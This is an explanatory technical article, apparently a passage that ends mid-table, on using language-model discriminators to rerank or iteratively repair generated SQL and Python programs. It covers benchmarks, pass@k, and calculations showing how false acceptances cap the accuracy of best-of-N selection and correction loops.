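# Using a language model to judge generated programs: reranking candidates versus iterative correction

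## Generating programs, judging them, and two ways to use the judgement

Large language models (LLMs) can write computer programs from a description in ordinary language. They write a program one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step they compute a probability for every possible next token. If the software always picks the most likely token, which researchers call greedy generation, the same request produces the same program every time. If it instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, repeated runs can produce different programs, some of which may be correct while others are wrong.

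Generating many programs helps a great deal, provided there is a way to pick out a good one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured this on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. One version solved 37.7% of their test problems with a single program per problem. With 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. But a user wants only one program, and choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. For another 33% of the problems, at least one of the 100 programs was correct, but this crude rule selected an incorrect one.

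A language model that reads the programs might choose better than that rule. The generator is the model that writes the programs. The discriminator is the model that scores them or classifies them as correct or wrong. Many papers call it a "verifier" or "judge", and it can be the same model as the generator with a different prompt. The candidate pool is the set of programs sampled for one problem, and coverage is the share of problems whose pool contains at least one correct program (77.5% for Codex above).

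There are two main ways to use a discriminator. Reranking, also called best-of-N selection, scores every program in the pool and returns the highest-scoring one. Iterative correction revises a program over several rounds, using the discriminator or a set of tests to determine what to revise and when to stop. When the generator and discriminator are the same model, iterative correction is called self-correction.

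### A query that runs and is wrong

Much of the research uses SQL, the standard language for querying databases made of tables. A text-to-SQL system receives a question and a schema (the list of tables and their columns) and writes a query that should fetch the answer. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, use this question as an example: "Which customers have both 'On Road' and 'Shipped' as order status?" The database has a table of customers and a table of orders. Here they are in simplified form, with invented rows:

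| customer_id | customer_name |
|---|---|
| 1 | George |
| 2 | Savannah |
| 3 | Lena |

| order_id | customer_id | order_status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | On Road |
| 2 | 1 | Shipped |
| 3 | 2 | Shipped |
| 4 | 3 | On Road |

A correct query builds two lists of names and keeps the names that occur in both:

```sql
SELECT c.customer_name FROM customers AS c
  JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
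  WHERE o.order_status = 'On Road'
INTERSECT
SELECT c.customer_name FROM customers AS c
  JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
  WHERE o.order_status = 'Shipped';
```

It returns George. If we keep only the first half and change its last line to select orders whose status is 'On Road' OR 'Shipped', the query runs without an error and returns George, George, Savannah and Lena. The column is right and the names belong to real customers, but this is the result for a different question. With AND instead of OR, the query still runs but returns nothing, because each row of the orders table holds only one status.

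Running a candidate query can expose some errors, but it can't confirm that the query is right. *GradeSQL* (Tritto, Farano and colleagues, 2025) separates execution errors, which the database reports, from semantic mismatches, where the query runs but returns the wrong rows. One of its baselines scores candidates on execution information alone: 0 for a query that fails, 0.5 for one that returns no rows, and 1 for one that returns at least one row. In the example, this baseline gives the AND query a lower score than the OR and INTERSECT queries, which tie at 1. To choose between those two, the discriminator has to compare them with the meaning of the question.

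### How researchers grade the programs

The usual grade for SQL is execution accuracy. Each benchmark question comes with a reference query written by a human annotator. The grader runs both queries and compares what they return. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, define it over $N$ questions as

$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n = \hat{V}_n),$$

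where $V_n$ is the result of the reference query, $\hat{V}_n$ is the result of the system's query, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A system can therefore word its query however it likes.

The weakness is that two different queries can return the same rows by luck. Suppose the orders table held only George's two orders. The OR query would return George twice, and a comparison that ignores repeated rows would pass it. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, measured how often this happens by altering reference queries slightly, for instance changing "at least 34" to "more than 34", and checking whether the results changed. A single database failed to expose 5% of the altered queries, while 1,000 randomly filled databases exposed more than 99%. Even the INTERSECT query above would fail a strict test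 of this kind, because it matches names, not customer numbers, and two different Georges with one order each could put "George" on the list.

Python benchmarks grade with tests. A test runs the program on a given input and checks the output, and a program counts as correct if it passes all of them. Five benchmarks account for most of the evidence on both languages:

- Spider (SQL). Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, collected 10,181 questions on 200 databases with several tables each, and no database occurs in both the training and the test portion.
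- BIRD (SQL). Li and colleagues collected 12,751 question-query pairs on 95 larger databases with messy contents, where many questions also need outside knowledge.
- HumanEval (Python). The Codex researchers wrote 164 problems by hand, with 7.7 tests each on average.
- MBPP (Python). Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, gathered 974 short tasks that an entry-level programmer could solve, with three tests each.
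- LiveCodeBench (Python). Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, took problems from programming contests and recorded their dates, so that one can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. By May 2024 the collection held 511 problems, with about 17 tests each.

These benchmarks are not equally informative today. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports success rates above 95% on HumanEval, so a discriminator can add almost nothing there. BIRD leaves more room for improvement. GPT-4 answered 46.35% of its development questions correctly in 2023, and *R³-SQL* (Han, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reached 75.03% on the same set with a 32-billion-parameter generator and trained rankers. The BIRD team measured human accuracy at 92.96% on the separate test set.

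Results for Python usually appear as pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw $n$ programs for a problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the probability that $k$ programs picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With 10 programs of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The more obvious formula, $1-(1-0.2)^5$, gives 0.67. The Codex researchers show that the obvious formula is biased.

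Pass@k measures coverage, the highest success rate that any selection method could reach with a pool of $k$ samples. In the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests" pick the best of $k$ samples. For any $k$ above 1, it is therefore not the success rate that a user would experience.

Whether a system may see the tests matters just as much. Public tests are part of the problem statement, and a system can run candidates against them before it answers. Hidden tests are only for the final grade. LiveCodeBench includes example tests in the prompt and uses unseen tests for grading. MBPP has only three tests per problem, and a common setup shows the first and hides the other two.

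### How a discriminator produces a score

The most common recipe is to put the candidate in a prompt, ask a yes-or-no question about it, and read off a probability. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, ask: "Is the SQL correct given the utterance?" ("Utterance" means the user's question.) Their prompt first shows a worked pair, one correct query with the answer "Yes" and one wrong query with the answer "No", then the query to be judged, and stops where the answer should come. The model computes its probabilities for the next token, and the score of candidate $c$ for question $q$ is

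$$s(c) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid q, c).$$

The probability the model assigns to "Yes" can serve as the score, so the model doesn't need to generate any text. A model that would answer "Yes" to both the OR query and the INTERSECT query may still give "Yes" a probability of 0.74 for one and 0.81 for the other, so the two can be ranked. Some commercial interfaces reveal only the five most likely tokens. If "Yes" is not among them but "No" is, the same researchers use 1 minus the probability of "No". If both are missing, they use 0.

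Slightly before this method was used on SQL, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) described it with "True" in place of "Yes", for models that evaluate their own answers, including code. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Scores are calibrated if, say, 90% of the programs that score 0.9 are correct. Poor calibration need not matter for reranking, which uses only the order of scores within one pool, so 0.52 still beats 0.48. But it matters a lot for a correction loop that stops when the score passes a fixed threshold, because the loop depends on the score's value as well as the order.

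Prompts differ in what they include. The one above contains the question and the query but no schema, whereas Tritto and colleagues include the schema and use a model they trained for this purpose on correct and wrong queries. In one variant, the tree-search researchers add the execution result to the prompt, either the first five rows the query returned or the word ERROR if it failed, and they set the score of any failing program to 0 regardless of the model's probability.

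A discriminator can also compare two candidates and name the better one. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) first groups candidates that return identical results and takes one query from each group. It then compares every pair of these representatives and selects the one with the most wins. The grouping addresses a problem that Han and colleagues point out, which is that two queries that return the same rows often receive different scores just because their wording differs.

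Finally, the judgement can be a written critique. In Chen and colleagues' Self-Debugging method, the model explains the query clause by clause, compares the explanation with the question, and then states whether the query is correct. This verdict doesn't give a fine-grained ranking, but the text can guide a revision.

### Reranking, step by step

1. Give the generator the schema and the question, and sample N programs. The tree-search study used 5 and GradeSQL used up to 32.
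2. If execution information is available, run each program and record the result.
3. Have the discriminator score each program separately.
4. Return the program with the highest score.

Suppose the pool for the customer question contains the OR, AND and INTERSECT queries, and a discriminator given only their text scores them 0.81, 0.35 and 0.74 (the numbers are invented). Reranking returns the OR query, so the user gets a wrong answer even though the correct query, INTERSECT, was in the pool. If the prompt also includes the queries' results, the discriminator can take into account that the OR query's output lists George twice, which is odd for a list of customers, and that the AND query's output is empty. The scores might then change to 0.40, 0.10 and 0.86, and reranking would return the INTERSECT query, but this isn't guaranteed.

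Reranking can only return a program that the generator wrote. If the pool had held only the OR and AND queries, even a perfect discriminator would not have helped.

### Iterative correction, step by step

Iterative correction is meant to get past that limit. The version in the tree-search study by Chen and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Sample 5 programs, score them, and take the best one. This is the same as reranking.
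2. If its score is above 0.99, stop and return it.
3. Otherwise put it in a new prompt under the label "Buggy SQL" and have the generator write fixed versions, again 5 of them.
4. Score the new versions and carry the best one into the next round.
5. Repeat until a score passes 0.99, until three rounds in a row bring no improvement, or until ten rounds have gone by. Return the best-scoring program.

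A loop that runs its full length can draw 50 revisions on top of the original 5 programs, so it may take far more computation than reranking. The generator also gets very little information from the discriminator in this loop. The score determines which program goes into the prompt and when the loop ends, but the only feedback in the prompt is the word "buggy", which appears whether or not the program has a bug. In the researchers' example prompt, the "buggy" query selects the distinct countries of singers older than 20, which correctly answers the question.

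The unlucky pool contains only the OR query (0.81) and the AND query (0.35), so reranking would return the OR query. The loop instead sends the OR query back for repair, and one of the new versions is the correct INTERSECT query, which scores 0.90. Because this is below the 0.99 threshold, the correct query goes back into the prompt labeled "buggy". If the next round yields a version with a needless extra condition that happens to score 0.93, that version replaces the correct one. The researchers saw such replacements in their trials.

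Self-Debugging uses a single line of revisions and no numerical score:

1. Start from one program. If there are several samples, discard those that fail to run and take one whose result is the most frequent.
2. Run it, and have the model explain what it does.
3. Have the model compare the explanation with the question and state whether the program is correct.
4. If the statement is "correct", or the maximum number of turns has passed, return the current program. Otherwise have the model rewrite it, with the explanation in view, and go back to step 2.

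The worked example in the paper starts with the OR query, which finds customers with either status, although the question is about customers with both. The explanation includes this mismatch, and the verdict is "wrong". The next query uses AND and returns an empty table because its two conditions exclude each other, as the explanation correctly states. The next rewrite uses INTERSECT, the verdict is "correct", and the loop ends. This outcome depended on every verdict being right. A mistaken "correct" at the start (a false acceptance) would have returned the OR query unchanged, and a mistaken "wrong" at the end (a false rejection) would have sent a good query back for another rewrite.

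A related method, tree search, uses the discriminator to score programs before they are complete. It keeps a list of unfinished programs and repeatedly extends the most promising one by a step, such as one SQL clause or one line of Python, until a complete program is on the list. In the tree-search study, the generator finishes each unfinished program in several ways, and the best score among the results becomes that program's score.

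### Opinion, tests and the answer key

Papers on these methods often use the terms "feedback" and "verification" without clearly identifying the source, which can be a model's opinion, tests available at run time, or the grading answer itself, called an oracle. The same correction loop can look excellent or useless depending on which source it uses.

A language model can judge a generated program for any question, but it can accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. Both errors remain possible when the model sees execution results, because it still has to interpret them.

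Tests are firmer evidence, since a program that fails a valid test is wrong. Passing is weaker evidence, because tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes an extension of HumanEval that has 80 times as many tests and fixes some incorrect reference solutions. Measured pass@k fell for almost every model, by up to 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100, because some programs that had counted as correct were wrong. For SQL there are usually no tests to run, because users who ask a question do not supply the right answer with it.

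An oracle scores candidates using the reference query or the hidden tests, which no deployed system has. It is legitimate in research for finding out how well a method would do with a perfect or nearly perfect discriminator. In the tree-search study, the oracle compares the first five rows of a candidate's result with those of the reference query and gives partial credit for matching cells. On the invented tables, the INTERSECT query would score 1, the AND query 0, and the OR query 0.4, since one of its four cells matches the single correct one.

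The Self-Debugging paper covers all of these situations, so how to interpret its results depends on the task. On Spider, the model must rely on its own judgement, helped by execution results. On MBPP, it sees one of the three tests and must still judge whether a program that passes that test is right. On a third task, translating C++ functions into Python, the problem statement includes all ten tests, and the loop revises a program only if it fails one of them. Those tests also determine the grade, so the loop never changes a program that would be graded correct. LiveCodeBench's repair task is partly similar, because the model receives an error message or a failing test only if its first program was wrong, and so never has to decide whether a repair is needed.

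The answer key also contains errors. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had SQL experts audit BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of 498 distinct questions, and found faults in 52.8% of them. For example, one question concerns enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but its reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. On 100 development questions, correcting the errors raised one system, CHESS, from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first among 16. The errors also affect any measurement of a discriminator against these labels, because a discriminator that correctly rejects the kindergarten query is marked wrong.

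## What a discriminator of given accuracy can add, by calculation

Some limits of reranking and repair follow from arithmetic alone. A selection method returns a correct program only if the pool contains one and the discriminator then chooses it:

$$P(\text{success}) = \text{coverage} \times P(\text{a correct program is chosen} \mid \text{the pool contains one}).$$

The second factor is at most 1, so accuracy can't exceed coverage. In the Codex experiment, the log-probability rule picked a correct program from about 57% of the pools that had one (44.5 out of 77.5). A better discriminator could have raised that share, but only a better generator or a larger pool could have raised coverage.

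### Choosing between two programs

Suppose the generator writes two programs for a question independently, and each is correct with probability $p$. The discriminator has discrimination accuracy $a$: given one correct and one wrong program, it scores the correct one higher with probability $a$. Both programs are correct with probability $p^2$, and then any choice is right. Exactly one is correct with probability $2p(1-p)$, and then the choice is right with probability $a$. Together,

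$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)a = p + p(1-p)(2a-1).$$

A single random sample would be correct with probability $p$, so the gain is $p(1-p)(2a-1)$. With $p = 0.6$, a discriminator with $a = 0.7$ raises accuracy to 0.696, and one with $a = 0.9$ raises it to 0.792. A perfect discriminator reaches 0.84, the probability that at least one of two samples is correct. At $a = 0.5$ the discriminator chooses at random and adds nothing, and below 0.5 it lowers accuracy.

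Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the same formula with AUROC in place of $a$. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct programs that score above a threshold against the share of wrong programs that do, for every possible threshold. For a single question it equals $a$, if ties count as half. Researchers often compute AUROC over all questions at once, though, which can overstate how well a discriminator separates correct from wrong programs for the same question, because part of the figure may come from telling easy questions from hard ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found this with a language model that scored repairs to real software projects. Its AUROC was 0.79 over all tasks but 0.75 within a task, and reranking depends on the within-task figure.

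The factor $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25, so a second sample can add at most 25 percentage points, and at $p = 0.95$ it can add less than five. The gain also depends on how $p$ varies between questions. If half the questions have $p = 0.9$ and the other half 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but the average of $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.24 to 0.15, and with $a = 0.9$ accuracy reaches 0.72 instead of 0.792. If the generator always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest, the gain is zero for any discriminator.

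### One correct program among many wrong ones

A discriminator that is highly accurate on pairs will pick the correct program less often from a larger pool. Suppose one of five candidates is correct, and the discriminator accepts or rejects each one, with each decision independently having a 90% chance of being right. The system then picks at random from the accepted candidates, or from all five if none were accepted.

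The discriminator accepts the correct program with probability 0.9. The pick is then random among the correct program and any of the four wrong ones that were also accepted, so the correct program's average chance of being picked is $(1 - 0.9^5)/(5 \times 0.1)$, or about 0.82. This case contributes 0.737 to the overall probability of picking the correct program. The discriminator rejects the correct program with probability 0.1, and that program can then be picked only if all four wrong ones are rejected too (probability 0.656) and the random pick falls on it (one in five). This adds 0.013, for a total of about 75%. If each verdict is right only 80% of the time, the total is about 55%.

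The same calculation for other pool sizes, still with a single correct program, gives:

| Pool size | Random pick | Verdicts 80% right | Verdicts 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 20% | 55% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% | 59% |
| 20 | 5% | 20% | 40% |

Each wrong program is another chance for a false acceptance. If only one program in a pool of 20 is correct, a discriminator that is right on nine pairs out of ten therefore picks a wrong program more often than not.

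### The ceiling set by false acceptances

In practice a larger pool usually contains more correct programs as well as more wrong ones. Let $t$ be the probability that the discriminator accepts a correct program and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Each new sample is then accepted with probability $s = tp + f(1-p)$. Iyengar proves that if the system draws $N$ samples, returns a random accepted one, and returns nothing when it accepts none, its chance of success is

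$$S_N = \frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr).$$

The second factor is the chance that the discriminator accepts anything at all, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The first is the precision: the share of accepted programs that are correct. It does not contain $N$, so no number of samples can improve it. For a hard question with $p = 0.2$ and a discriminator with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the numbers are:

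| Samples | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 69% |

If $f$ were 0, success would approach 100% for any positive $t$, because the system could make up for false rejections by drawing more samples. More samples cannot correct a false acceptance, because it ends the search.

### Why a weak model may never catch a strong one

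Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, turned this ceiling into a comparison between models. It had seemed possible that a cheap, weak model could match an expensive one by trying again until its program passed the tests. Whatever the weak model finally returns has passed, so its chance of being correct is its precision. If a strong model's very first program is correct more often than that, then the weak model can't catch up with any budget:

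$$P_{\text{strong}}(\text{correct}) > P_{\text{weak}}(\text{correct} \mid \text{passes}).$$

To see whether this happens, they used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the discriminator and the much larger test suites of the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as the truth. A program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones is a false acceptance. One such program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned each number into an integer. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. Dropping problems with faulty tests left 150 from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, and most wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each MBPP problem.

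Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests, and the relationship was close to linear across model families. Several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Much of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems, less than 90% of the passing programs were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these problems. The limits for the weakest models are less certain. Command Light, a small model from Cohere, had no passing program for a substantial fraction of the HumanEval problems, even after writing 1,000 programs for each.

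Iyengar reports replicating this result, but he computes a different number, which moves in the opposite direction. Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. Iyengar uses it for $f$, the share of *wrong* programs that pass, and on HumanEval this rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both results can be true if the stronger model's mistakes are subtler but much rarer. In an invented example where every correct program passes, suppose a weak model is correct 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is correct 85% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. In both cases, 4.5% of all programs are wrong but pass. These make up 31% of the weak model's passing programs and 5% of the strong model's.

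People wrote the tests that served as discriminators here, and the researchers dropped the problems on which the original tests had failed programs that passed the extended ones. Deployed systems rarely have such tests. Stroebl and colleagues did not determine how tests written by a language model would change the results, but expected that they might widen the gap. The inequality also holds when a language model is the discriminator, but the measured percentages do not apply there.

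### How many attempts are worth making

In the formula for $S_N$, more samples never reduce the chance of success. Stroebl and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the best number of attempts is often below ten, because they also penalize mistakes. A correct program scores 1, a wrong program that passes scores $-c$, and returning nothing scores 0, with no penalty for computation.

This would not produce a best number of attempts for any single question. If a share $q$ of the accepted programs is correct, an acceptance is worth $q - c(1-q)$ on average. That is positive when the precision $q$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 80% for $c = 4$. The best policy is therefore either to keep trying until a program passes or not to start.

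There is a best number of attempts because problems differ in difficulty and the difficulty of a given problem isn't known in advance. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two levels of difficulty, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. The model writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy problems (58% of the total) and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so 96% of accepted programs are correct on easy problems but only 37% on hard ones. The chance that the problem is hard rises from 42% before the first attempt to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. With $c = 1$, a second attempt still has positive expected value, but a third has negative expected value.

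The experiment had the same outcome. The researchers drew 200 programs per problem from models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, shuffled their order 1,000 times, and computed the average reward after each number of attempts. With $c = 4$, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. When $c$ is high enough, the best number is zero, so the model is not worth using for the task. For the Code Llama and Command families, though, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose only slowly with further attempts, so the best number was much higher at low values of $c$. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference, and they did not measure how much harm a mistake does in any real deployment. For someone who only counts solved problems ($c = 0$), the argument for stopping early no longer holds, and only the ceiling still applies.

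### Picking the top score from ever larger pools

With a yes-or-no discriminator, a larger pool can be useless but not harmful, as long as mistakes cost nothing extra. Reranking by score doesn't have this guarantee. Suppose that for some question 60% of the generator's programs are correct and score 0.8. Another 39% are wrong and score 0.3. The last 1% contain a rare mistake that happens to look excellent to the discriminator, and they score 0.95. The discriminator ranks 97.5% of pairs correctly. Reranking returns a correct program if the pool contains at least one of them and none of the rare ones, which has probability $0.99^N - 0.39^N$:

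| Pool size | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60% | 83% | 94% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

At 50 samples, almost all the benefit of the discriminator is gone, and at 100, returning the first program without judging it would be better. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. The more candidates there are, the more likely the top score is an overestimate. They prove that, under some conditions on the method, the average true quality follows one of four patterns as the pool grows. It keeps rising, keeps falling, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

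Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how much quality best-of-N loses compared with a good reference policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is large if the generator rarely produces the answers that the reference policy would give, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared error of the score on the generator's output. The first term shrinks as the pool grows, because the pool becomes more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because the pool reaches further into unusual answers where the score may be badly off. An upper bound doesn't show that the loss really happens, but they also construct cases in which it grows at the rate of the second term. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they observed accuracy that first rose and then fell with $N$.

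For answers that are simply right or wrong, Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy can fall with more samples only if the ROC curve is non-concave, meaning that somewhere on the scale a higher score goes with a *lower* chance of being correct. In the invented example, this happens at the very top of the scale. Even with a concave curve, accuracy can level off below 100%. The limit depends only on $p$ and on how much more likely a correct program is than a wrong one to get the very highest scores. If it is nine times as likely and $p = 0.2$, the limit is 69%, the same as for the yes-or-no discriminator with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$.

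They also prove that results from small pools are almost useless for predicting results from large ones. Results from small pools depend on how the discriminator orders ordinary programs, while results from large pools depend on the few programs with extreme scores. On one GSM8K question, several discriminators gave nearly identical accuracy with up to three samples and then diverged. So a trial with five candidates is weak evidence of how well the same discriminator would do with 500.

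One remedy, used by Khalaf and colleagues, is to tune the pool size to find the turning point. Huang and colleagues replace best-of-N with a sampling rule that limits how far the choice can stray from the generator's usual output, and they prove that its quality will not fall below a certain level as $N$ grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a simpler rule that lowers each candidate's score according to how unusual it is. In the invented example, such a penalty would help only if the rare mistakes also looked unusual.

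### One round of repair

Repair can produce a correct program that was not in the pool, but it can also destroy one that was. Four rates determine the outcome of a round:

- $A$: the probability that the discriminator sends a correct program for revision (false rejection).
- $B$: the probability that it sends a wrong program for revision.
- $r$: the probability that revising a wrong program fixes it.
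- $d$: the probability that revising a correct program breaks it.

After one round, the share of correct programs is

$$p' = p(1 - Ad) + (1-p)Br,$$

so the round helps only if $(1-p)Br > pAd$. Take $p = 0.6$ again. In a good case, with $A = 0.2$, $B = 0.7$, $r = 0.3$ and $d = 0.2$, repair fixes 8.4% of all programs and breaks 2.4%, and accuracy rises to 0.66. In a bad case, with $A = 0.4$, $B = 0.4$, $r = 0.15$ and $d = 0.3$, repair fixes 2.4% and breaks 7.2%, and accuracy falls to 0.552.

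The discriminator in the bad case rejects correct and wrong programs equally often, so it provides no information about correctness. Using it to choose between two samples would leave accuracy at 0.60, but using it for repair lowers accuracy by almost five points.

The better the generator is, the harder it is for repair to help. With the good-case rates, repair breaks even at $p = 0.84$. A generator that is right 90% of the time would drop to 88.5%, because repair has few wrong programs to fix and many correct ones to break.

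Instead of revising a rejected program, one can discard it and draw a new one. The new program is correct with probability $p$, so the gain is $p(1-p)(B-A)$. This equals the two-sample formula, since a yes-or-no discriminator with these rates has $2a - 1 = B - A$. In the good case, redrawing gives 0.72 and revision gives 0.66, with the same number of generated programs. With the other rates unchanged, revision would have to fix 51% of the wrong programs to match redrawing. Revision does better on hard questions if $r$ is still 0.3. At $p = 0.05$, it adds about 20 points, while redrawing adds about two. But $r$ may well be lower on such questions, because a model that almost never writes a correct program for a question may not be able to repair a wrong one either.

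### Repeated rounds

Now let the loop continue until the discriminator accepts a program. Let $x$ be the probability that the loop ends with a correct program if the current one is correct, and $y$ the same probability if the current one is wrong. Then

$$x = (1-A) + A\bigl[(1-d)x + dy\bigr], \qquad y = B\bigl[rx + (1-r)y\bigr].$$

In the first equation, the loop either accepts the correct program and ends, or revises it and continues with a correct or a broken one. In the second, accepting the wrong program ends the loop in failure, so only a revision can lead to a correct final program. In the good case the solution is $x = 0.97$ and $y = 0.40$. Starting from $p = 0.6$, final accuracy is $0.6 \times 0.97 + 0.4 \times 0.40$, or about 0.74. In the bad case $x = 0.85$ and $y = 0.08$, and final accuracy is about 0.54. Most of the remaining failures in the good case are wrong programs that the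 discriminator accepted, because it accepts 30% of wrong programs in each round and the loop never revises a program after accepting it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, analyse a loop without this exit, in which every answer goes through every round. They use two rates: the probability that a correct answer stays correct, which is $1 - Ad$ in the notation above, and the probability that a wrong one becomes correct, which is $Br$. Accuracy then approaches

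$$\frac{Br}{Br + Ad},$$

wherever it started. This gives 0.84 for the good case and 0.33 for the bad one. A good loop therefore does better if it keeps going after an acceptance, since a wrong program that slipped through gets judged again, and a bad loop does better if it stops. If nothing correct ever breaks, the limit is 100%.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on eight models and eight datasets, including HumanEval. They asked each model the question again with its previous answer in view, estimated the two rates from a single round, and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds, which supports the form of the theory, at least for loops of that length. The test can't separate bad judgement from bad repair, because the model judges and repairs its answer in the same step.

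### When errors are not independent

All these calculations make assumptions that are not quite true: that samples for a question are independent, that the discriminator's errors are independent, and, when a calculation uses one value of $p$ for a whole benchmark, that the questions are equally hard.

Differences in difficulty between problems reduce coverage. In Iyengar's example, a single attempt by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, succeeds 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Combining two models helps less than one would hope, since they tend to fail on the same problems.

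Candidates for one question can also share errors. If the four wrong programs in the pool of five all contain the same mistake, the discriminator may accept all four or reject all four. With verdicts that are right 90% of the time, the chance of picking the correct program is then about 85%, compared with 75% if the verdicts were independent. So correlation isn't always bad for selection. It concentrates the failures in fewer questions, but on those questions the discriminator accepts the shared mistake every time, and drawing more programs that contain it won't help.

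Correlated errors are the main limit on what repeated verdicts can add. If nine independent verdicts were each right 90% of the time, their majority would be right 99.9% of the time. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, which is the condition under which voting lowers the ceiling, and measured success hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls added 4.8 points with 64 samples. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which studies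 answers to questions about medical images, proves a general limit. Under mild conditions, extra checks can raise the expected quality of the chosen answer by at most $\sqrt{I/2}$, where $I$ is the information (in nats) that they add about which candidates are good, and is zero if they always repeat the earlier verdict.

The same problem affects repair loops. The limit of 0.84 assumes that the discriminator judges an unchanged program afresh in each round. If it always gives the same program the same verdict, an accepted wrong program stays accepted, and continuing after acceptance is no better than stopping. A correct program that it rejects is rejected every round until a revision breaks it or changes it enough to pass. In self-correction, the model may also misread the question in the same way when it judges a program as when it wrote it. A model that takes "both" to mean "either" can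 write the OR query, explain it accurately, and accept it. $B$ is then lowest for the mistakes the model is most likely to make.

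## How accurately language models judge programs

The calculations so far assumed a value for the discriminator's accuracy. Researchers measure it by showing a model programs already labelled correct or wrong and counting its mistakes, without using the verdicts to select or repair anything. Published results range from no better than chance to about one mistake in a hundred. Newer models do better, but much of the variation comes from which wrong programs the researchers chose and which mistakes they counted.

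### Why the measures disagree

A discriminator can raise its AUROC over a whole benchmark just by telling easy questions from hard ones. Discrimination accuracy avoids this problem because it is measured only between programs for the same question. False acceptance and false rejection rates depend on whether each program's score clears a threshold, not on how it compares with other programs' scores.

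Suppose a benchmark has two questions with ten programs each. Seven programs are correct for the easy question and three for the hard one. Discriminator A always scores correct programs above wrong ones for the same question, but it gives higher scores to all the programs for the hard question, perhaps because they are longer and look more thorough. Discriminator B distinguishes only the easy question from the hard one, so it gives all ten programs for a question the same score. Both accept any program that scores above 0.5.

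| | Easy question (correct / wrong) | Hard question (correct / wrong) | Discrimination accuracy | AUROC | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
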